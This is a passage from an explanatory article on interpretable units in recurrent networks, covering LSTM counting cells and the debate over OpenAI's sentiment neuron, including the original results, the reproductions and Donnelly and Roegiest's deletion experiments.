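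An LSTM cell counts by keeping its forget gate $f$ and input gate $i$ open. With $f = 1$ and $i = 1$, the update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + g$, so the cell goes up or down by 1 with each symbol when $g$ is 1 or −1. With $f = 1$ and $i = 0$ it holds the count, and with both at 0 it resets. All these gate values are at the ends of the gates' range, where they are easy to keep stable.

The GRU uses one gate both to keep the old value and to add the new one. Its update is $h_t = z h_{t-1} + (1 - z)\tilde{h}_t$, where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate between −1 and 1. The new value lies between the old value and the candidate, so the state never leaves the range from −1 to 1. To count within that range, the GRU has to hold its gate at precise intermediate values, which are hard to find and maintain. The state of a plain tanh recurrent network is limited to the same range.

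A GRU could reproduce only one of the two hand-built cells exactly. In the quote cell, $i$ is exactly $1 - f$, so a GRU could use the same rule. The line counter needs both gates open at once, which a GRU can't do, but a GRU could let a value fade towards −1 over the course of a line, and this would probably be good enough for 70 characters. The theory therefore doesn't predict that an LSTM should do better than a GRU on *War and Peace*, and the two were about equal in Karpathy and colleagues' comparison. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) argues that counting ability is linked to success at language modelling, partly because LSTMs tend to do better than GRUs at language tasks, but that difference is absent for this novel.

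### Trained counters drift

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM and a GRU, with ten units each, on aⁿbⁿ with *n* up to 100 and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with *n* up to 50. On the first language, the LSTM was correct up to *n* = 256, while the GRU was already accepting strings with one *b* too many at *n* = 39, well within its training range. On random strings with nearly equal counts, the LSTM scored 100% on the first language and 98.6% on the second, while the GRU scored about 87% on each. Plots showed individual LSTM cells counting up and down, but the GRU's units were much harder to interpret.

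The LSTM failed beyond 256 because its gates were not fully saturated, which is also why the weaker quote cell faded. If a cell goes up by 0.99 for each *a* and down by 0.98 for each *b*, the error grows by 0.01 per pair and reaches a whole unit after 100 pairs. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, found that LSTMs miscount on sequences much longer than those in training, and that standard training does not saturate the gates.

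The problem may lie partly in what training rewards. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compares a hand-built LSTM that gives the right probabilities for aⁿbⁿ at any length with the best LSTM found by training, which first fails at *n* = 73. A follow-up, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), starts training from perfect hand-built networks. Only one objective consistently led to networks at least as good as the starting ones. It minimises the combined length of a description of the network and the data encoded using it, which penalises weights that need many digits. Under the usual objectives, training could move away from a perfect solution. A trained quote cell is therefore unlikely to be as clean as the hand-built one, though it doesn't need to be for quotations of a few hundred characters.

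The claim that LSTMs can count without limit also depends on what "finite precision" means. If a cell can take only a fixed number of values, every recurrent network is a finite automaton with a very large number of states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata, and proves the same for networks with one hidden layer and the ReLU function. Weiss and colleagues had grouped those ReLU networks with LSTMs as able to count. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) conclude that state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, can count with unlimited precision, but with fixed-width arithmetic can recognise only languages that finite automata recognise. In practice the limit for an LSTM is high, since a 32-bit cell that goes up by 1 at a time is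 exact to over 16 million.

For some newer recurrent networks, flipping a quote cell is harder than counting characters. Whether a text is inside straight quotation marks depends only on parity, meaning whether the number of marks so far is odd or even. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites earlier proofs that state space models can't track parity if the multipliers they apply to their state are never negative. In tests in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), the LSTM and the plain recurrent network scored 100% on parity at every length. A state space model called S5 scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and so did three versions of the transformer, which has no running state to flip.

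## How was the sentiment neuron found, and how well did it work?

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron while testing whether a network that only learns to predict the next byte also learns things that are useful for other tasks, such as telling whether a review is favourable. Earlier attempts of this kind had been disappointing. Skip-thought vectors, a method from 2015, came from a network that learned to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence in a book, and they performed worse than models trained directly on labelled examples of each task. Radford and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small and that novels were the wrong training text for tests that often consist of reviews, so they trained a larger network on reviews.

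### The reviews and the network

Their model was trained on Amazon product reviews that Julian McAuley and colleagues had introduced in 2015. Without duplicates, the collection has over 82 million reviews from May 1996 to July 2014 and more than 38 billion bytes of training text, nearly 12,000 times the length of the copy of *War and Peace* that Karpathy and colleagues used. Radford and colleagues split the reviews into 1,000 equal parts and kept one for validation and one for testing.

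To choose an architecture, Radford and colleagues trained small versions of several candidates for one pass through the data and compared their losses. They chose a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 cells, which learned faster than an ordinary LSTM of the same width and reached a lower loss in the time available. They report no search for a sentiment cell in the ordinary LSTM, so their results don't show whether the architecture mattered for finding one.

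Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) set out the design in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*. Before it computes its gates and candidate content, the multiplicative LSTM combines the input $x_t$ and the previous visible state $h_{t-1}$ into an intermediate vector:

$$m_t = (W_{mx}x_t) \odot (W_{mh}h_{t-1})$$

It then uses $m_t$ wherever the LSTM would use $h_{t-1}$:

$$i = \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{im}m_t), \quad f = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fm}m_t)$$

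$$o = \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{om}m_t), \quad g = \tanh(W_{gx}x_t + W_{gm}m_t)$$

The updates of the memory $c_t$ and the visible state $h_t$ are the same as in the LSTM.

A multiplicative LSTM applies different weights to the previous state depending on the current byte, whereas an ordinary LSTM uses the same weights for every byte. The vector $W_{mx}x_t$ holds 4,096 numbers specific to the current byte, and each of them scales one entry of $W_{mh}h_{t-1}$. This has the same effect as giving every byte its own matrix for transforming the previous state. Storing a separate 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each of the 256 bytes would take about 4.3 billion weights, but the multiplicative LSTM needs only five matrices of that size, one more than an ordinary LSTM. These five contain about 84 million weights, which is nearly all of the network's parameters and roughly the number of reviews in the dataset.

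This might help a quote cell, for example. A plain recurrent unit can't flip at quotation marks because its weight is fixed, but the weight could now be +5 on ordinary characters, which would keep the unit's sign, and −5 on a quotation mark, which would reverse it. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), which contains an earlier description of the design, explains that LSTM gates were added because such flexible transitions make information harder to preserve over many steps, and an LSTM's memory is good at keeping information undisturbed.

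Krause and colleagues expected the multiplicative LSTM to recover better from surprises. They compared it with a two-layer LSTM on the 100-megabyte Wikipedia file from Karpathy's blog post, and picked out the 10% of characters with the highest loss, averaged over the two networks. Both networks had a loss of roughly 6.3 bits on these characters. On the next character, the multiplicative LSTM's loss was 2.26 bits and the two-layer LSTM's was 2.48, a gap of 0.22 bits, twice the gap over the whole text.

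Radford and colleagues trained their network for a single pass through the reviews, using truncated backpropagation on chunks of 256 bytes. They processed 128 chunks at a time and updated the weights about a million times. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the speed as 12,500 characters per second, at which 38 billion bytes would take 35 days. The finished network had a loss of 1.12 bits per byte.

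### From a review to 4,096 numbers

Radford and colleagues used labels only after this training. To classify a text, they ran the network over it from an all-zero state, applied tanh to the 4,096 final cell values, and fed the results to a linear probe.

Radford and colleagues formatted each text to match the training data, where a newline marked the end of a review. They replaced newlines inside a text with spaces, because the network would otherwise have treated each one as the start of a new review and discarded what it had stored. They also put a newline and a space before each text and a space after it, to imitate the boundaries between reviews.

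The network's own weights stayed fixed, so the labels could affect only the 4,096 weights of the probe, a logistic regression classifier, and its constant. For two classes, with the label $y_n$ equal to +1 or −1 for example $n$, the classifier minimises

$$\sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n(w \cdot s_n + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $s_n$ is the list of cell values for the example, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. The first sum is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The last term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Earlier work on skip-thought vectors had used an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights. Radford and colleagues switched to L1 for text classification because it did better with very few labels.

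### How the L1 penalty pointed to one cell

An example with two cells shows why L1 favours a small number of features. Suppose that cell A is +1 after favourable reviews and −1 after unfavourable ones, and that cell B is +0.5 and −0.5. To give favourable reviews a score of +1, the classifier's weights must satisfy $w_A + 0.5w_B = 1$. The L1 penalty is 1 for A alone, 2 for B alone, and somewhere in between for any mixture, so it is smallest when B's weight is exactly zero. The L2 penalty is also 1 for A alone, but only 0.8 for weights of 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B, so the classifier uses both.

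The same thing happens with thousands of cells. The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. A cell keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset this pull. The L2 penalty's pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so L2 leaves many small weights but hardly any zeros.

L1 regularization is known to need fewer labelled examples than L2 when most features are irrelevant. Radford and colleagues took L1's advantage as a clue that most of their 4,096 cells had little to do with sentiment, which made sense because the network had learned to predict bytes, not to classify reviews. They noticed that the classifier used "surprisingly few of the learned units". When they compared how much each cell contributed on several datasets, a single cell stood out.

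Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever released the trained network in *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, which allowed other people to repeat this step. In *Sentiment Neuron*, a May 2017 blog post, Chada fitted a classifier with an L1 penalty to restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The weight on cell 2388 was far larger than the rest. Several other cells had moderately large weights. Chada coloured reviews by their values too, but couldn't see an obvious pattern.

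Scoring cells against labels is a better way to find them than looking through coloured text, because every cell gets a score on the same scale and nobody has to judge which of thousands of pictures looks interesting. The word "unsupervised" in the name of OpenAI's post refers only to how the network learned. Without some labelled reviews, there would have been no quick way to tell cell 2388 from the other 4,095.

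However, the method can give zero weight to a cell that carries sentiment information, as it does to cell B in the example above, whose sign is perfectly correlated with the label. A zero weight means only that the classifier could use other cells at a smaller penalty. Donnelly and Roegiest (2025) found in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* that a classifier retrained without the sentiment cell did almost as well.

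### What the cell does as the text goes by

Radford and colleagues plotted the cell's final value for the reviews in IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. The researchers also coloured the text of six reviews to show the cell's value after each character. They picked these six at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the examples show the cell at its clearest. The accuracy figures cover whole test sets and better reflect how it usually behaves.

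In the coloured reviews, the neuron's value shifts sharply at strong words such as "best" and "horrendous". It also shifts at the ends of sentences and phrases. In one of OpenAI's examples, a sentence about how most of something "got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end, although "in the film" has no negative meaning.

Chada saw the same pattern in Yelp reviews, where the largest changes usually came at a full stop. Isolated negative words such as "expensive" had little effect on the value in a favourable review. Some of the failures are easy to understand. One review began with sarcasm, which the cell registered as praise, and ended by praising a different restaurant. In another, the cell stayed positive through clearly negative phrases, and Chada had no explanation.

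Radford and colleagues describe the cell as an estimate of the local sentiment of a review. The line counter, by contrast, adds up contributions from every character since the last line break. If a review complains for three paragraphs and ends on a compliment, the cell's final value may mostly reflect the compliment. The cell also changes when a sentence is complete, so it does more than detect positive words. But a few coloured reviews can't show how much of its behaviour comes from grammar and how much from individual words.

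### Accuracy on sentiment

The main result was on the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. A classifier that used all 4,096 cells was right on 91.8% of the test sentences. The best earlier result was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. The treebank also labels the phrases within each sentence, for a total of 76,961 labels, but Radford and colleagues used only the 6,920 labels for whole sentences.

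They then trained the classifier on fewer labelled sentences, averaging the results over 100 runs for each training set size. With 11 sentences, it matched a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and with 232 it matched the ensemble.

Eleven examples can be enough to choose among 4,096 cells. If each cell's sign were a coin toss, about four cells would match all 11 labels (or all 11 opposites) by luck. But the penalty favors cells whose values differ most between the two classes, since these need the smallest weights, so a cell with two well-separated clusters of values has an advantage over cells that fit by accident.

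The lead of 1.6 percentage points over the ensemble amounts to only about 29 of the 1,821 sentences in the binary test set. The result for small numbers of labels is more impressive and probably more important in practice, because labels cost money and raw reviews were already available in large numbers.

On IMDB, Radford and colleagues tested the single cell by itself. They fitted one threshold and called a review positive if the cell's final value was above it. They compared this with the classifier on all of the cells and with published systems:

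| Method | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Word counts with representations from unlabelled reviews (2011) | 88.89% |
| Linear classifier on strings of up to three words | 91.87% |
| The sentiment cell and one threshold | 92.30% |
| LSTM pretrained on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned | 92.76% |
| All 4,096 cells | 92.88% |
| Best published result at the time | 94.09% |

Adding the other 4,095 cells raised accuracy by 0.58 percentage points. On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, the full classifier got about 145 more right than the single cell, which got roughly 1,900 wrong. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost all of the information the network keeps about sentiment is in that one cell's value.

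The 92.30% accuracy is strong evidence that the cell tracks sentiment. It covers every review in a large test set, whereas Karpathy and colleagues showed their quote cell only on selected passages. But it doesn't show that the other cells carry little information about sentiment. If many cells carried the same information, adding them to the best one would also raise the accuracy very little. Radford and colleagues had separate evidence that the cell affects the network's output, because holding it at +1 or −1 changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

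### Where the results were weaker

The next table compares a classifier on all 4,096 cells with the best competing result that Radford and colleagues list for each dataset.

| Dataset and task | All 4,096 cells | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, five classes | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, positive or negative (MR) | 86.9% | 83.1% |
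| Customer reviews, positive or negative (CR) | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (SUBJ) | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Polarity of opinions in news text (MPQA) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Microsoft Paraphrase Corpus | 75.0% | 77.4% |

The network outperforms the competing methods on short reviews and trails them nearly everywhere else. The customer reviews come from Amazon, and Radford and colleagues say they almost certainly overlap with the training text. The network wasn't trained on their labels, but it may have been trained on some of the sentences, so the 5-point lead on that dataset deserves less weight than the others. MPQA is the most informative of the weaker results because the task is again to judge whether an opinion is positive or negative, but the opinions aren't in reviews, and the method falls 4.8 points short.

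Radford and colleagues were confused that the network lost on five-class sentiment when it had won on two classes with the same sentences. The gap is only 0.7 points, or about 15 of the 2,210 test sentences, so there may not be much to explain.

The Yelp dataset, with 598,000 reviews, was ten times larger than any other tested. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It reached 95.22% with all the labels. A linear classifier that used no neural network, only the 500,000 most common strings of up to five words, reached 95.64%.

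OpenAI offered several reasons for this ceiling. Yelp reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which product reviews seldom mention. A linear classifier on a fixed list of numbers also can't keep improving with more labels the way a network trained for the task can. Finally, the byte-level network seemed to concentrate on the last few sentences of a long text, and OpenAI suspected that the network had trouble remembering information over hundreds or thousands of steps.

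Chada's results raise some doubt about the last reason. He compared the lengths of Yelp reviews that the sentiment cell classified correctly and incorrectly, and the two distributions looked the same. If long reviews were the problem, they should have been more common among the errors. He compared the distributions by eye and for only one cell, so his result doesn't rule out a loss of information in the state as a whole.

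Chada also classified Yelp reviews by calling a review positive if the cell's value was above zero, which was right about 93.67% of the time. He describes this as classification without any labelled data, but choosing the cell, unlike setting the threshold, did use labels. The accuracy is nearly the same as the 93.66% that Radford and colleagues report for a classifier trained on weighted word counts with hundreds of thousands of labels.

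The weakest results came from SICK, a test in which a system scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The correlation with human scores was 0.792, against 0.858 for skip-thought vectors and 0.868 for the best system in the comparison. Many SICK sentences describe images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on product reviews to capture the exact meaning of a caption. The result supports their suspicion that the training text matters a great deal, but it also means that their representation was good for reviews and not for English in general.

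### The repeat run

The sentiment cell could have been an accident of a single training run. Neither version of the preprint from April 2017 addresses this, but the version that Radford and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2018 conference has an added section on the stability of the representation. In it, they describe a second network with the same settings as the first except for how they parameterised the weights. The second network's best single cell, which they chose using a validation set, scored 92.42% on the IMDB test reviews, compared with 92.30% for the original cell. They took this as a sign that the sentiment unit is "an example of a convergent representation", meaning one that different training runs arrive at independently.

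The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only two runs. Choosing the best of 4,096 cells on a validation set will always produce one that looks good there, but chance alone would not make that cell right on 92% of 25,000 other reviews. Radford and colleagues give no figures for the second-best cell in either network, so we can't tell whether the best cell outperformed the rest by as much in the repeat run as in the first.

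### NVIDIA's reproduction

Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, trained the same architecture at NVIDIA on the same reviews. Their main aim was speed. They cut the training time from a month to about four hours by spreading the work over 128 graphics processors. Along the way they trained several networks with 4,096 cells and tested each with a classifier on all the cells:

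| Network | Bits per byte | Treebank, two classes | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 processors, one month | 1.12 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| 8 processors, full precision, 74 hours | 1.104 | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| 8 processors, mixed precision, 24 hours | 1.108 | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| 128 processors, mixed precision, 3.5 hours | 1.132 | 90.1% | 90.4% |

The overall result holds up well, since all of these networks come within about 2.5 points of the original. But the treebank scores of the retrained networks vary by 1.4 points, almost as much as the original network's lead over the earlier ensemble. The two networks trained on eight processors predicted the next byte slightly better than the original but did slightly worse on sentiment. A wider network with 8,192 cells did better on both, reaching 1.038 bits per byte and 93.8% on the treebank.

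These accuracies don't measure the single cell's performance. NVIDIA's *sentiment discovery*, the project's code repository, includes a script that fits a classifier to all the cells, ranks them, and fits a second classifier to the top one alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the network, and they say that both their copy and NVIDIA's have a strongly predictive cell but with the opposite polarity, so high values go with negative reviews.

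The change of sign is to be expected. Suppose the weights that produce a cell's candidate content in a trained LSTM are reversed in sign, along with the weights that read its output. The cell will then hold the negative of its old value at every step, but the network's predictions will be exactly the same. This is also true of the multiplicative LSTM. Either sign therefore works equally well in training, and the random starting weights determine both the cell's sign and which of the 4,096 positions it takes up.

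### Surprise, and a claim about large networks

In OpenAI's post, the researchers said they were "very surprised" that the network had learned an interpretable feature and that predicting the next character had led it to the concept of sentiment. They believed this was "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step of their input, but wrote that the underlying phenomena remained "more mysterious than clear". In the paper they suggested that sentiment may be especially useful for predicting reviews and that the LSTM's gates may favour single cells, but they did not test either idea.

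The results on short reviews and small numbers of labels are good support for the view that next-step prediction teaches a network useful features. OpenAI pursued this idea in 2018 with the first GPT model, a transformer that learned to predict the next token of text from books before it learned any labelled task. The evidence that such features end up in single cells was more limited, because it came from one architecture, one kind of text and one concept.

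Denk (2018), in slides for a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, describes smaller versions of the experiment, which give a little evidence on the effect of scale. No sentiment unit appeared after training on 0.2 million reviews. The classifier improved with more training text, and networks with 4,096 cells did better than those with 2,048 or 1,024. The length of the training chunks made almost no difference.

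## Did the sentiment really sit in that one unit?

OpenAI's post called the sentiment cell a "direct dial" for the sentiment of the text the network generates, and Radford and colleagues concluded that the cell holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest disputed that conclusion at a 2019 information retrieval conference, because their classifier did almost as well without the cell.

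The two groups were partly arguing about different things. A cell can have any of four properties that are easy to confuse:

- It is predictive if its value tells you whether a text is favourable.
- It is sufficient if it holds nearly all the sentiment information in the state, so that the other cells add little.
- It is causal if changing its value changes what the network predicts or writes.
- It is necessary if no other part of the state holds the information, so that anyone who loses the cell loses the sentiment.

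Suppose a network keeps identical copies of a perfect sentiment signal in cells A, B and C, and its output layer uses only A. Each cell is predictive of sentiment and sufficient to classify it, but only A has a causal effect on the output. No cell is necessary for classification, because a classifier that loses one can use another.

There is solid evidence that the sentiment cell is predictive. One threshold on its value classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, and Donnelly and Roegiest reached 84.5% to 91.5% accuracy with the cell on four datasets. The other three properties need separate tests.

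### Holding the cell at +1 or −1

To test whether the cell affects the output, Radford and colleagues held it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote reviews. They printed five random samples for each setting. With the cell at +1, one invented customer calls a hammock the best ever and likes the pictures on it, and another recommends a pair of trousers. With the cell at −1, one complains that a package arrived blank with no barcode and calls it a waste of time and money.

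All the negative samples contain negative sentences, but some also contain praise. One calls something for a baby's crib a great little item, then says it is hard to attach. Another likes the look and fit of a cover before complaining about a piece at the back. Radford and colleagues suggested that the praise might reflect the training text, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

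If this explanation is right, the cell does not fully control the sentiment. If it did, the network would write as if in the middle of a bad review whenever the cell was at −1, however many good reviews it had seen. The bias would have to come from elsewhere, such as the constants in the output layer or other cells that react to the words just written. Alternatively, real one-star reviews may often contain some praise, in which case the samples are realistic. Radford and colleagues did not check how often real one-star reviews do this.

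The paper also gave no score for the test, such as the share of a thousand samples that matched the setting, and no samples generated without fixing the cell. Because the training text is imbalanced, the network would probably have written mostly favourable reviews anyway, so the five positive samples are weak evidence. The negative samples are much stronger evidence. If at most one review in six is a one-star review, the chance of getting five in a row without intervention is less than 1 in 7,000. Even ten samples are therefore good evidence that the cell is causal, but they are little evidence of how reliably setting it controls sentiment.

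It is also unclear whether they fixed the memory $c$ or the visible state $h$. They describe setting the "sentiment unit" in the text and fixing its "hidden state" in the caption to the samples, which could mean either. Fixing $h$ at 1 would override the output gate, so the cell would affect every prediction at full strength, even where the gate would usually have hidden it. The code that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever released only extracts features from text, so it does not show which one they fixed.

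Chada tried the same thing with the released weights. He started the text with "I can't" and held the cell at its positive value, and the network wrote a review by someone who couldn't wait to try the other flavours. But some samples did not match the setting. He also held a different cell, 801, at −1. The network called something the greatest movie ever, and he suspected that this cell was related to sentiment too. A single favourable sample is weak evidence of that, for the reason given above.

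### A measured score for the dial

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the results of the overwriting test in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. Their network, based on NVIDIA's implementation, had 4,096 cells. They took 1,000 real reviews from each of two datasets and used the network to write 20 new reviews from each one. A separate classifier, which was about 96% accurate on real reviews, then checked whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

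| Share of new reviews with the original's sentiment | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Network running freely | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment cell held at +1 or −1 | 70.7% | 70.1% |

The standard errors are around one point, so the gain of 7.5 points on Amazon is real and the small drop on Yelp is probably noise. Even with the cell held at the right value, about three in ten reviews came out with the wrong sentiment, so "direct dial" is too strong a description.

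The experiment probably understates the cell's influence, though. The network had already processed a review with the intended sentiment, so fixing the cell mostly repeated that information. A stronger test would set the cell to the opposite sentiment from the review and count how often the new text matched the cell. The classifier may also have made more mistakes on machine-written text than on real reviews, which would pull both rows of the table towards 50%.

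### Deleting the cell from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest used the weights OpenAI had released. They trained the same kind of classifier that Radford and colleagues had trained on the final cell values, but in three versions. One used all the cells, one used every cell except the sentiment cell, and one used only the sentiment cell.

| Cells given to the classifier | Treebank, two classes | Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | Customer reviews (CR) | IMDB |
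|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment cell | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment cell only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

A classifier does not need the sentiment cell. Without it, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets and rose by 0.11 points on the treebank. On all four datasets, the other 4,095 cells together did better than the sentiment cell alone.

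On IMDB, a classifier using only the sentiment cell made about 11% more errors than one using the full state. It made 39% more on the treebank and 35% more on the customer reviews. Radford and colleagues had published the single cell's accuracy only for IMDB, the dataset on which it comes closest to the full state. "Almost all" is a fair description for long film reviews, but an overstatement for single sentences.

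Donnelly and Roegiest make one claim that their data don't support. They write that including the cell appears to "hinder performance" on the treebank, but removing it raised accuracy by only 0.11 points, or two sentences out of 1,821. They also deleted each of the 4,096 cells in turn. The most helpful deletion raised accuracy to 92.15%, which is seven more correct sentences than with all the cells. That cell was barely better than chance when used alone. Out of 4,096 tiny changes, some will look helpful by luck. Deleting several of the cells whose removal had helped brought no substantial improvement, as one would expect if luck explains most of the gains.

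### A hundred cells at random

To find out how widely the information is spread, Donnelly and Roegiest used the treebank to train a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 cells. The accuracies were roughly normally distributed, and most were higher than the sentiment cell's, which fell in the lower tail.

The sentiment cell can't explain this. A random set of 100 of the 4,096 cells has about a 2.4% chance of including it, so only around 24 of the 1,000 sets would have contained it. The result is strong evidence against the idea that the rest of the state has little to do with sentiment.

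The comparison is weaker evidence about individual cells, because it compares one weight with a hundred. Many poor predictors can combine into a good one. If each of 100 cells indicated the right class 60% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Real cells make overlapping mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a random set could still match the sentiment cell without containing any cell nearly as good.

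Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each cell separately, and report that some cells "rival" the sentiment cell. They don't say in the text how many do or how close they come. If several do as well, the name "sentiment neuron" is largely a result of which cell the L1 penalty happened to favour. If the next best cell is right 75% of the time, this cell is special, even though others also carry information about sentiment.

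In another test they removed cells from the treebank classifier one at a time, starting with the cell that had the highest weight. Accuracy had fallen to the sentiment cell's level when about 100 cells remained, and then it dropped steeply. This would suggest that the 100 least useful cells together are as good as the sentiment cell, but only if they ranked the weights by size. If they ranked them by signed value, the last cells left would have had large negative weights, and those cells are useful.

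### "Wonderful" and "Terrible"

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested whether the final state depends too much on the end of a text. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example and measured the accuracy of the classifier that used all 4,096 cells, then repeated this with "Terrible". For IMDB they tried both one added word and ten.

| Dataset | Unchanged | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
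|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, two classes | 91.76% | 52.17% | 72.16% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | 87.52% | 57.22% | 59.52% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 91.38% | 77.06% | 48.01% |
| IMDB, one word | 92.28% | 91.16% | 90.69% |
| IMDB, ten words | 92.28% | 50.30% | 53.17% |

About half of the treebank's test sentences are negative, so 52% is close to what a classifier would score by calling everything positive. One word at the end of a sentence overrode almost everything before it. IMDB reviews are about ten times longer, and one word made little difference to them, but ten words overrode them in the same way.

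The weakness comes from how the classifier reads the network as well as from the sentiment cell. When Donnelly and Roegiest gave the classifier each cell's average over the whole text instead of its final value, the added words hardly mattered, and accuracy on the treebank stayed at about 89%. The classifier was less accurate with averages than with final values on the three datasets of short texts, but slightly more accurate on IMDB. Using both raised IMDB accuracy from 92.28% to 93.86%.

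This gain of about 1.6 points is roughly twice what the other 4,095 final values add to the sentiment cell. So on long reviews, more information about sentiment is missing from the final state than is lost by reading only the sentiment cell instead of the whole final state. This fits the earlier signs that the cell tracks local sentiment and that the network concentrates on the last few sentences. It does not strictly contradict Radford and colleagues, who were writing about the information the network retains.

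The test's results look more damaging to the cell than they are. A favourable review that ends in "Terrible" is odd, and a human reader might also hesitate over it. The classifier had never seen such endings in training. The test is a good reason not to use the final state in a product that strangers can type into, but it has little bearing on whether the sentiment information is in one cell or many.

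### Why the IMDB scores differ

The single cell scores 92.30% on IMDB in the original paper and 91.46% in Donnelly and Roegiest's. Both groups used the same trained network, so the gap can't come from differences between training runs, such as those among the networks that Puri and colleagues trained.

The most likely cause is the data. Donnelly and Roegiest say that they shuffled each dataset and split it into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. If they pooled all 50,000 labelled reviews, they tested on 10,000 instead of the standard 25,000, and many of the 10,000 would have been training reviews for Radford and colleagues. Chance differences between test sets of these sizes are typically about 0.3 points, so a gap of 0.84 is larger than one would expect from the split alone. (They may not have reshuffled every dataset. Their treebank accuracies all correspond to whole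 numbers of correct answers out of 1,821, the size of the standard test set.)

How the text was prepared could account for some of the rest. IMDB reviews contain HTML tags for line breaks. Radford and colleagues say in the ICLR 2018 version of their paper that they removed these tags to match the training text, but Donnelly and Roegiest do not mention this step. Tags that were rare in the training text might disturb the network's state, especially near the end of a review.

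The classifier probably matters less. With only one input, logistic regression amounts to a threshold like the one Radford and colleagues fitted. It predicts "positive" whenever $ws + b$ is above zero, which for a positive $w$ means whenever the cell's value $s$ is above $-b/w$. Logistic regression is fitted to give good probabilities rather than to maximise accuracy, so its threshold may differ slightly. But the cell's final values form two well-separated clusters, so a small shift would change the label of few reviews.

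The classifier on all 4,096 cells also scored 0.6 points lower in Donnelly and Roegiest's tests than in the original (92.28% against 92.88%), so most of the gap between the studies has nothing to do with the single cell. Comparisons within one study are safer than between the two, and within each study the classifier on all cells beats the single cell on IMDB by less than one point.

### What deleting the cell from a classifier can't show

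Donnelly and Roegiest leave the language model unchanged in their experiments, so its sentiment cell works normally while the model processes the whole review. They then delete the cell's final value from the list of numbers they give to the classifier, and retrain the classifier without it. The new classifier can still use any other trace of sentiment in the remaining 4,095 numbers.

The network's own output layer cannot adjust in this way, because its weights were fixed when training ended. If it relies mainly on the sentiment cell to choose between "great" and "awful", copies of the information in other cells won't help when that cell is deleted. In the example above with cells A, B and C, deleting A from a classifier's inputs does not reduce its accuracy, but deleting A inside the network removes sentiment from the network's predictions.

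The other cells may even have got their information about sentiment from the sentiment cell. Each cell's visible value feeds into the gates and candidate content of every cell at the next step, so by the end of a review a hundred random cells may hold traces of sentiment that came from it. Deleting the sentiment cell's value after the last byte leaves those traces in place.

So Donnelly and Roegiest refuted the claim that nothing else in the state carries sentiment. They did not show that the language model could do without the cell, or claim to have tested that. They considered their findings consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, who had questioned the importance of interpretable units in other networks.

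The overwriting test shows that an extreme value of the cell changes the text, but not that the network depends on the cell's ordinary values. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a study of transformers, includes the same caveat about its own steering results. Shifting the models' internal values along a sentiment direction changed their answers, which demonstrates sensitivity but "not that the model normally relies on these directions".

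### The experiment that would settle it

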